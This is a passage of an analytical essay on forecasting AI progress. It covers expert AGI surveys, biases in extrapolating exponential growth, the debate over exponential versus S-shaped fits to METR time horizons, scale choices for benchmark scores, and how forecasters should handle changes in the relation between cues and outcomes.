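The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it isn't the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Her overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that point at roughly 2057. This is approximate, because no single expert need have given all the median answers. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 isn't conditional on AI arriving this century, although it does assume that science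 continues undisturbed.

### Agreement and disagreement

LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same answers about AGI, even though they differ in training and forecasting record. Their agreement is weaker support for those answers than it would be if they had used separate evidence. They follow the same model releases and can read the same earlier surveys, so they may share the same errors. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters, Samotsvety and Steinhardt all wrongly expected slow progress on MATH.

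Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this consistency strengthens the signal. It does to some extent, but the methods are less independent than they look. Alexander describes how Metaculus's dates moved earlier in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a large language model. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built a model that estimates when computing power will be cheap enough to train human-level AI. She later moved its median from 2052 to 2040, partly because GPT models were more impressive than she had expected. Both forecasts responded partly to the same progress in language models.

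Disagreement is more informative, because it sets a minimum for the errors. As with Brier scores, the average squared error of a group's dates is the squared error of their mean plus their variance. If researchers' dates have a standard deviation of 20 years, their root-mean-square error will be at least 20 years whenever the event happens, and exactly 20 only if their mean is correct. Grace and colleagues also observe that widely differing answers limit how many respondents can be close to the truth.

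The group's average may still be good. Individual forecasters may also have given wide ranges, so an outcome far from a forecaster's median wouldn't necessarily show overconfidence. But a client who follows one expert from a group whose forecasts vary widely is likely to be badly wrong, however well that expert explains her reasoning.

Different definitions cause some of the scatter, but Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Some of them must be weighting the cues badly, and the current evidence does not show which.

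### How the dates have moved

Revisions offer another check. Someone who expects to bring her date forward next year should bring it forward now, so a good forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable. They also shouldn't be too large. If she starts with a probability p₀ and later reaches p_T, and uses the evidence correctly, then her expected total movement is

$$E\Big[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Big] = p_0(1-p_0) - E\big[p_T(1-p_T)\big]$$

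The right side is the uncertainty she expects to remove, which can't exceed 0.25. Someone who goes from 50% to 80%, down to 40% and up to 75% has moved by 0.37. This can happen once by chance, but if it happens on question after question, she is overreacting to news.

Metaculus's forecasts look suspicious by this standard. On one question, users forecast when an AI will be able to pass the SAT, play video games and pass a Turing test, among other things. The forecast began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3. According to Alexander, users then pushed the date about 15 years later for no clear reason, and moved it earlier again in 2022. This is only one question, and its forecasts are dates, so the formula doesn't apply directly.

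Forecast dates have moved towards the present less steadily than people often suppose. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that respondents surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. That is earlier than any date in the three surveys above, except the most recent survey. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the 170 respondents were attending a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the field's 100 most cited authors. People who work on building general AI may well expect it sooner.

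Surveying the same people twice helps avoid mistaking a change in respondents for a change of opinion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in late 2019. Their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

In LEAP, the same 264 experts and superforecasters also twice forecast AI's impact by 2040, in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. They used a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most forecasts barely changed, but 15% of participants raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

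A forecast date can also change because the forecaster redefines the event. Cotra moved her forecast to 2040 partly because she lowered her bar for what counts as transformative AI. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025, while many other forecasts were moving earlier. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was the early 2030s. Both expected superintelligence to take another year or two after that.

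Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 surveys to see whether researchers were forecasting a particular date or just giving a comfortable number of years. Apart from real news, a forecast of a particular date should have stayed the same over those six years, while a standing answer of "about ten years from now" should have moved six years later. The forecast for the median milestone moved three years later. AI had improved a great deal by 2022, which should have made the dates earlier, so many respondents were probably giving a number of years that sounded reasonable.

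The early end of a date forecast can sometimes be scored. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, and it didn't arrive. That multiplies the odds that they are better forecasters than someone who said 1% by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which is hardly any evidence. The 2023 survey's 10% date is 2027. If that year also passes without such a machine, the same odds for its respondents will fall by about as little, but if one arrives in time, they will rise tenfold.

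## When the relation between cues and outcome is curved

Most of the benchmark forecasts described above were too low, but AI Digest's respondents forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was already 55% when the survey opened. A forecaster who treats a curved relation as a straight line can make both mistakes.

The lens model's regressions are linear, so they assume that one more unit of a cue always adds the same amount to the outcome, whatever the level of that cue or any other. If an extra month of progress adds three points to a benchmark score of 2%, it must also add three points to a score of 50%. When an expert's forecasts correctly reflect a curved relation, the lens model captures that skill only in C, the correlation between the residuals of the two regressions.

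The relation between cues and AI progress is nonlinear in several ways. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so each year adds more hours than the last. Benchmark scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Some outcomes have thresholds, so a system may improve for years without winning a medal and then win one after a small further gain. The effect of one cue can also depend on another. On ARC-AGI-3, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting from medium to max added 24 points with the Standard harness but only 0.2 points with the Provider Adapter.

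### Scores between 0 and 100%

The *logit* of a score p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It is zero when p is 50% and has no upper or lower limit. Suppose the logit of a benchmark score rises by one each period, and a forecaster draws a straight line through the first two scores.

| Period | Score, starting at 2% | Straight line | Score, starting at 20% | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
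| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 8.5% | 64.9% | 60.9% |
| 3 | 29.1% | 11.8% | 83.4% | 81.4% |
| 4 | 52.7% | 15.0% | 93.2% | 101.8% |

If the benchmark starts at 2%, the line falls far behind the true score. If it starts at 20%, the line runs slightly low for two periods and then predicts a score above 100%. If it had started at 50%, the line would have been too high immediately, predicting 96% in period 2 when the true score was 88%. The logit rises at the same pace in each case, but a small rise in the logit moves the score by p(1 − p) times as much, where p is the current score. That factor is 0.02 at a score of 2%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.05 at 95%.

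A high correlation doesn't rule out this problem. In the series that starts at 2%, time alone predicts the five scores with an R_e of 0.95. The score in the next period would be 75%, but the best-fitting line through those five gives 58%.

Logits also help to distinguish a ceiling effect from a real interaction between cues. Astra's score with the Provider Adapter was already 98%, so it had little room to rise. But even in logits, the higher reasoning setting added 0.98 with the Standard harness and only 0.14 with the Provider Adapter, so the ceiling explains only part of the difference.

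When the relation between difficulty and success is curved, a model's average success rate can also differ from its success rate on a task of average difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty, but half the tasks are two logits easier than that and half are two logits harder. It will solve about 97% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, or 66% overall. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, argues that this effect greatly changes 80% horizons. It estimates Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty but 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen tasks, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. The size of the effect is disputed. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model also allowed for varied difficulty and gave recent systems 80% horizons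 about twice as long as METR's. He suspects the difference comes from tasks whose human completion times are only estimates.

### How people extrapolate exponential growth

In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series by intuition. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of them gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

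Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), give an example of this kind of series. An index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years from 1971 to 1975, and the correct extrapolation for 1980 is 22,026. They also describe the model that Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted to the answers. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people continue it as though the factor were

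$$\alpha\, e^{\beta b}$$

A participant whose α and β both equal 1 would answer correctly. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. In the example b is 1, so someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.20 multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72. She predicts about 400 for 1980, which is less than 2% of the correct answer and lower than the 613 she would get by extending a straight line through the last two numbers.

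Extra data made people worse at extrapolating exponential growth in Wagenaar and Timmers's *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978). They gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven points from the same curves. For example, some saw 3, 20 and 148, while others saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148. Students who saw seven points gave answers about a third as large as those given by students who saw three. The researchers think people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink as points are added. If AI forecasters do the same, a chart of every model release could make them expect less growth than a chart with one model a year.

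People extrapolated more accurately when the series was inverted, so that it fell instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students declining series, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and asked some of them for the value five years later. The median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students extrapolated correctly. An AI forecaster could try this by charting the falling cost of reaching a fixed score alongside the score itself.

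Psychologists disagreed about how people made these forecasts. Jones (1984) argued in *Perception of inflation* that people extend a polynomial, a curve built from powers of time, and never think in growth factors. The 1978 experiment counts against the simplest version of this idea. A polynomial through seven points rises faster than one through three, so people who saw more data should have given higher answers, but they did not.

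The pattern also appeared outside the laboratory. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes people guessing the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Over the whole period they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They can't have been allowing for a future slowdown, because the days had already passed.

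Expertise helps somewhat. In the 1975 study, experience mostly raised α, so experienced people gave larger numbers without becoming more sensitive to the growth rate. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people on scatterplots. Participants extended straight trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones. Both mathematical knowledge and a logarithmic scale reduced the error. Studies cited in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* still found this bias among people with advanced mathematical education.

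None of these experiments tested AI forecasters, who have seen many charts with logarithmic scales. The forecasts of AI Digest's respondents implied that AI revenue would grow 3.4-fold in 2025, and it grew about 4.8-fold. With α set to 1, that corresponds to a β of 0.78, far better than the students'. The respondents' problem was also harder in one respect, because they had to consider that something might interrupt the growth, while the experimenters told the students that nothing would.

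### The dispute over METR's time horizons

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date, which models growth as exponential. The line explains 98% of the variance. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the horizons themselves, using 15 leading models from METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Such a curve grows exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point, and then levels off. METR had placed the inflection far in the future, but the paper's fit puts it at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

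They also proposed a second model, which treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what a base model can do:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, b and r are S-shaped curves for base ability and reasoning, and the γs are constants. The reasoning part applies only to models trained to reason. In the fitted version, the base ability curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would pass its own in June 2026.

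This model can look like exponential growth for a long time. Each S-curve grows exponentially before its inflection and is nearly flat afterwards. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so when one part levels off, its contribution is lost, and growth continues only if something new replaces it. Extending METR's line in effect assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues assume in their forecast that they won't, but acknowledge that data on past horizons can't settle which assumption is right.

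Their evidence that the S-curves fit better is weak. Average squared error was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5, 14 and 18 minutes. But METR chose its line to minimise errors in the logarithm, whereas the single S-curve minimises errors in minutes, the unit of the comparison. Measuring in minutes also gives the early models almost no weight. Missing a three-hour horizon by 20% adds 1,296 to the total squared error, while predicting five minutes for a model whose horizon is 30 seconds adds only 20. Both S-shaped models also have more adjustable parameters than the exponential, and nobody tested any of them on models left out of the fit. Ge and colleagues concede all this and say their aim was to show that the exponential forecast is fragile. The conference version, *Position*, repeats that caution in its abstract,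 although its full title includes the claim that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

### Why early data fit both curves

The growth equations show why the two shapes are so hard to tell apart. *Exponential adoption of battery electric cars* sets them out for another technology. If n is the quantity as a share of its ceiling and a is the growth rate, then

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = a\,n \quad\text{(exponential)}, \qquad \frac{dn}{dt} = a\,n\,(1-n) \quad\text{(S-shaped)}$$

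When n is 1%, the extra factor is 0.99 and the curves are practically identical. An exponential that matched the early data would later overstate the S-curve by a factor of 1/(1 − n):

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential too high by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

Even at half the ceiling, the exponential is too high by only a factor of two. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to over twenty, so one model's horizon couldn't reveal a gap of that size. Going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes a little over three of the original doubling times. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, forecasters could go about 20 months with little sign of a slowdown.

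The reanalysis that questioned the 80% horizons, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found the same ambiguity in the other direction. Its author fitted four growth curves, all of which matched the existing results about equally well. Their mean dates for reaching a 50% horizon of a given length were far apart:

| Curve | One month of human work | 125 years of human work |
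|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law (faster than exponential) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that adding models from before 2024 might rule out some of these curves. The author added them, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, although the older models introduced a kink in the trend that no smooth curve fitted well.

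### The replies and the later data

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, posted on the blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, is a blunt reply to Ge and colleagues. It accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but argues that this needn't happen just when someone analyses the trend. Forecasters of solar power, for instance, kept predicting that annual installations were about to level off, but installations kept growing. According to the post, AI progress likewise didn't level off with the next model released after the February analysis.

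It also suggests that people who don't understand what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. If AI's current trend began in 2019, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. This depends heavily on the start date. If the trend last changed when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, it was less than two years old in May 2026, and the chance is about 54%. The post's examples come from a list of mistaken predictions of levelling off, so they can't show how often such predictions are right. The post does mention one trend that flattened, the airspeed record.

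Later measurements count strongly against the single S-curve. A symmetric S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so under this curve horizons could at most double from their June 2025 level. No model at that time came near the 4 hours 49 minutes that METR later measured for Claude Opus 4.5, so the ceiling would be well below ten hours. All three estimates METR (2026) gave for GPT-5.6 Sol exceed ten hours, though METR considers none of them robust.

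Sol is weak evidence for or against the two-part model, because that model's forecasts stay close to METR's until about July 2026. A fair test has to use AI models released after that. Newsroom America reports that METR's updated measurements in November showed some capabilities still growing exponentially. Zvi reports that METR's study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Neither result looks like a plateau, but they don't settle the matter, because the November update uses new tasks and the Anthropic study uses a different index. Growth may also be slower on messier real work, as Naam argues.

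The shape of the curve also depends on the unit of measurement. Ge and colleagues cite research by Sinha and others showing that slowing gains in accuracy per step can still produce exponential growth in task length. If a model must get every step right, 99% accuracy per step gives it an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and raising accuracy to 99.5% doubles that length to 138 steps. Progress can therefore be slowing on one measure and exponential on the other, so a forecaster who describes it either way has to name the measure.

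### Changing the scale and testing the forecast

An analyst can make many of these relations linear by transforming the data before running a regression. Epoch AI, for example, takes logarithms of time horizons and combines mathematics benchmarks on a logistic scale that accounts for each question's difficulty.

Choosing the scale still takes judgment. In Costa's comparison of MMLU with its harder successor, the slope is close to 1 when scores are converted to logits but 1.98 when they are converted to logarithms. Costa points out that the logit isn't necessarily the right choice just because scores have limits.

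A held-out test can help to choose between percentage points and logits. The next table shows two predictions of the end-of-2025 score for each of AI Digest's four percentage benchmarks. Both add the average rise on the other three benchmarks to the original starting score, but one averages the rises in percentage points and the other in logits.

| Benchmark | Start | Predicted from points | Predicted from logits | Outcome |
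|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 99.6% | 94.2% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 61.7% | 76.4% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 42.3% | 11.2% | 40.7% |

Forecasts made in logits are more accurate on three of the four benchmarks, but their error on FrontierMath is so large that their typical error is higher overall, at 16 points against 12. FrontierMath rose by 3.5 logits, while the others rose by between 1.2 and 2.1. Four benchmarks are too few to show which scale is better in general, but they show that switching to logits doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

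This test also makes both methods look more accurate than they would be in a real forecast, because it uses rises that nobody knew when the year began. To test a forecast, an analyst should fit each curve to the models released before some date and predict the later ones. The four curves in the reanalysis fit well, but it didn't test them this way. Its scores measure how well each curve fills in a missing result among the others. When two curves still agree about the held-out models, analysts can at least publish the date when they expect the curves to diverge, as Ge and colleagues did.

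Changing the scale can't reveal a ceiling that the data haven't approached. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's problems have faulty answer keys, so that no model can score above 60%. The next table compares this benchmark with a sound one. Both scores start at 2% and rise by one logit per period, measured relative to each benchmark's own ceiling.

| Period | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
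| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| 4 | 52.7% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 75.2% | 50.2% |
| 6 | 89.2% | 56.0% |

After period 2 the scores differ by less than a point, which is smaller than the error of about two points that chance alone would produce on a test of 300 problems. An analyst who took ordinary logits of the faulty benchmark's scores would see rises of 0.98 and 0.94, which look like a steady trend, and would forecast nearly 90% for period 6. Someone would have to check the answer keys to find the ceiling at that stage.

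## When the relation between cues and outcome changes

The answer keys in the last example were faulty from the start, so a single curve described that benchmark throughout. But sometimes the relation between cues and outcome changes, and then even a curve that fitted every past case will give wrong forecasts.

If the relation between cues and outcome is fixed, whether straight or curved, the same cue values lead on average to the same outcome at any date. An analyst can check this by comparing old and new cases that have the same cue values. Suppose benchmarks that stood at 30% in 2023 gained 10 points over the next six months, and benchmarks that stood at 30% in 2025 gained 25. No transformation of the starting score can explain the difference, because the starting score is the same in both years.

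Matching is possible for benchmark scores because scores on new benchmarks keep starting near the bottom. It is harder for training compute because the largest recent models have no older counterparts, so a bend in the relation at the top of the range looks just like a change over time. Comparing smaller recent models with large older ones helps. Researchers do this when they measure algorithmic efficiency, which Costa describes as the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

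The relation can also appear to change because an analyst has left out a cue. The two-part model from Ge and colleagues covers every AI model since GPT-2 with one formula. An analyst who records only release dates may see a break when reasoning models arrive, but the relation stays fixed if the analyst also records whether each model had reasoning training. Recording this earlier wouldn't have helped anyone foresee the break, because the cue didn't vary until reasoning models arrived, so nobody could have estimated its weight.

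### Two cues that trade places

Suppose an outcome depends on two uncorrelated cues with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. All variables are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Predictability (R_e) is then √(0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.82. An expert weights the cues in the right proportion, so her matching (G) is 1. Her consistency (R_s) is 0.9, and C is zero. Her achievement is 1 × 0.82 × 0.9, or 0.74.

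Now the true weights switch to 0.2 and 0.8, and she keeps her old ones. Her matching becomes

$$G = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.32}{0.68} = 0.47$$

and her achievement falls to 0.47 × 0.82 × 0.9, or 0.35. The task is as predictable as before, and she is as consistent as before. She is just applying rules that have gone out of date.

| Achievement | Before the switch | After the switch |
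|---|---|---|
| Expert who keeps her old weights | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Model of her judgments | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Expert who weights both cues equally | 0.64 | 0.64 |

When the relation changes, the model of her judgments loses even more accuracy than she does. Equal weights are less accurate by 0.11 while the old relation lasts and more accurate by 0.29 once it ends, so they do better on average if the chance of a change is above about 27%.

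An analyst who pooled equal numbers of cases from before and after the switch would miss it. The regression would give each cue a weight of 0.5, with a predictability of 0.71, and the expert's matching would be 0.86 and her achievement 0.55. She would look like a fairly good judge of a moderately difficult task, which was not true in either period.

### Training compute as a weaker cue

Training compute is plausibly a cue whose weight has changed. According to Ge and colleagues, capabilities first grew because developers scaled up data and model size, and when that became too expensive, reasoning training kept growth going. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include.

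Only seven systems in the public record have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon, too few to test directly whether the relation between the two changed when reasoning models arrived. Splitting them at that point would leave three or fewer on one side, and the usual confidence interval for a correlation needs at least four.

Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers examined the company's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models have risen on the company's own version of Epoch AI's composite index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause. A forecaster who assumed that each increase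 in compute would produce the same gain as before would have predicted about half the progress.

METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but calls that figure very uncertain. It gives little weight to informal polls in which staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It also warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

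Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

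Even if the numbers are right, a forecaster has to decide whether they show a one-off jump or a lasting change of pace. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year and rose by 19 last year. If 9 of those points were a one-off jump, the forecast for next year's rise is 10 points, but if the pace has changed, it is 19. The data on public models alone would fit a one-off jump. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting change more likely, but outsiders know least about that part of the data.

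### Doubling times that depend on the starting year

Epoch AI had already found an earlier acceleration across the whole field. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. OpenAI released o1-preview five months after the estimated start of the acceleration, so reasoning models can't fully explain it unless that estimate is somewhat early.

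Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its index had grown 14 points a year since September 2024, with little sign of a second acceleration. This doesn't contradict METR's finding, because Epoch AI's index follows the best public model from any company, while Anthropic's follows one company's models, including unreleased ones.

The growth of time horizons also seems to have sped up, but the size of the speedup depends on where the analyst starts the trend. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three periods. The last column of the table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the new suite, 320 minutes, and extends it for a year at each of that suite's doubling times.

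| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 92 hours |

The interval for models since 2023 excludes 196 days on the new suite, which is evidence of a break, but includes it on the old one. The results differ because the new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 at the start of the period by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's at the end by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR gives no interval for models since 2024, the period with the fastest growth and the fewest models.

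METR's later correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but it affects the trend less. If it cut the horizon of the newest model in a two-year period by 20% and left the oldest model's unchanged, an 89-day doubling time would lengthen to only about 93 days.

A single model's estimate can't settle which trend is right, because it depends heavily on how it is calculated. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, when the three trends implied horizons of roughly 7, 8 and 9 hours. In its March note on modelling choices, METR estimates the model's horizon at 12 hours, above even the fastest trend. Using only METR's private tasks, the estimate is 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the slowest trend. The 12-hour estimate would have dropped to 9 hours if the model had performed better and never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, because failures on easy tasks make the fitted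 curve shallower and push its halfway point towards longer tasks.

Other estimates of the doubling time from 2026 are close to four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four. In January, a METR researcher said that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. These estimates support a shorter doubling time than the original seven months, but they draw largely on the same measurements and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

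### When laboratories train for the test

A cue can also lose validity because people act on it, as developers do when they train for benchmarks. Epoch AI says that some people's job is to raise the SWE-bench Verified score, and that Anthropic often lists this benchmark first when it announces a model. Such effort is a reason to expect higher scores on the benchmark, but also to trust those scores less when forecasting how well models will do ordinary work.

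Suppose a score is the sum of a model's general ability, with a standard deviation of 1 across models, and an unrelated gain from training for that benchmark. If the gain has a standard deviation of 0.3, the score correlates with ability at 1/√(1 + 0.3²), or 0.96. If some developers start training for the benchmark much harder than others and the standard deviation of the gain rises to 1, the correlation falls to 0.71. If every model's gain instead rises by the same amount, the correlation stays at 0.96 but every score now overstates ability, and an analyst who checks only correlations won't notice the change.

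Comparing a model's results on public and private tasks can raise the suspicion that it was trained for the test, without confirming it. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 10%. Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, mostly because of RE-Bench, where it always solved one problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. The note suggests that a few tasks may have happened to suit the model, which is especially good at optimisation problems.

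Models can also improve more on tasks that computers can grade than on those they can't. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for success, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. As laboratories train more on checkable tasks, scores on those tasks may indicate less about how well models do other work.

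Records of real work offer another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

One can fit METR's curve to these figures by treating every task in a row as if it took the geometric midpoint of that row's range, about 2.8 hours for one row and 5.7 for the other. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two rows can't support precise estimates, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation shows how Naam can find slow growth at 80% success in a year when the 50% horizon on real tasks may have grown quickly.

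Both of these horizons are far shorter than those of leading models on METR's suite. A forecaster could adjust for this gap if it were constant. The benchmark becomes a worse cue only if the gap keeps changing, and seven months of data from one company aren't enough to tell whether it does.

### How people respond to change

Experiments suggest that people can follow changing cues under good conditions. In Speekenbrink and Shanks's *Learning in a Changing Environment* (2010), participants predicted an outcome from cues whose relation to it shifted, sometimes abruptly and sometimes gradually. They adapted to both kinds of change and had good insight into what they had learned. But they got feedback on one case after another, which people who forecast AI progress rarely do.

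People tend to misjudge how strongly to react to signs of change. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) asked participants to watch a series of random signals and estimate the chance that the process producing them had changed. The researchers varied how often changes happened and how clearly the signals distinguished the old process from the new. Participants paid too much attention to the latest signals and too little to these conditions. They tended to overreact when changes were rare and the signals noisy, and to underreact when changes were common and the signals clear.

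AI forecasters can overreact or underreact to new evidence. A single benchmark record is a noisy signal, so changing a long-range forecast after each release is likely to be an overreaction. A gain across many benchmarks and several companies is a much clearer signal, especially in a field where new training methods arrive often, and forecasters may respond to it too slowly.

Experience doesn't necessarily teach people whether they can trust their intuitions. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein argue that people develop trustworthy intuitions only if their environment is regular enough to learn and they get enough practice and feedback to learn it. They also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor sign that these conditions hold.

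*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting where people learn from the setting where they use what they learned. A learning environment is "kind" when the two settings match and "wicked" when they don't. A change in the relation between cues and outcome can turn a kind environment into a wicked one without warning.

### Beliefs learned from a few cases

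The lens model doesn't describe this learning. Kane and Broomell (2020), in *Applications of the bias-variance decomposition to human forecasting*, point out that it treats a forecaster's beliefs as fixed quantities for the analyst to estimate. Statisticians think of a fitted model as one of many they might have obtained, because other noisy data would have produced a different one. Kane and Broomell propose treating beliefs the same way, as learned from noisy data. They argue that this can help explain which environments people judge well and why averaging independent forecasts works.

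On this view, the expert's matching of 0.47 after the switch isn't enough to show poor judgment. Keeping most of her old weights may have been sensible if she had seen only two cases since then, but not if she had seen 200.

The usual decomposition for statistical models divides expected squared error into squared bias, variance and noise that no forecast can remove. It shows how much old evidence a forecaster should keep. Suppose she estimates AI's pace of progress by averaging past cases, each of which measures it with a standard deviation of 2. The pace changed by an amount δ four cases ago. If she averages the last n cases, where n is at least 4, her expected squared error about the new pace is

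$$\delta^2\left(1 - \frac{4}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{4}{n}$$

The first part is the squared bias from using outdated cases, and the second is the variance from having few cases.

| Cases averaged | Change of 0.5 | Change of 1 | Change of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, all since the change | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 5.31 |

A forecaster does best to keep many old cases after a small change, even though she knows they are out of date, and to discard them after a large one. In practice, she doesn't know how large the change was or when it happened, and has to estimate both from the same few cases.

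### Looking for a break

An analyst can first fit the trend over several periods, as METR did, and check whether the estimates differ by more than chance would explain. A longer period gives a less noisy estimate but takes longer to reveal a change. Trying many starting dates and reporting only the most striking result makes it more likely that noise will be mistaken for a change. With five independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. The chance is lower when the periods overlap, but still higher than for a single test. The analyst should choose the periods beforehand or publish the results for all of them.

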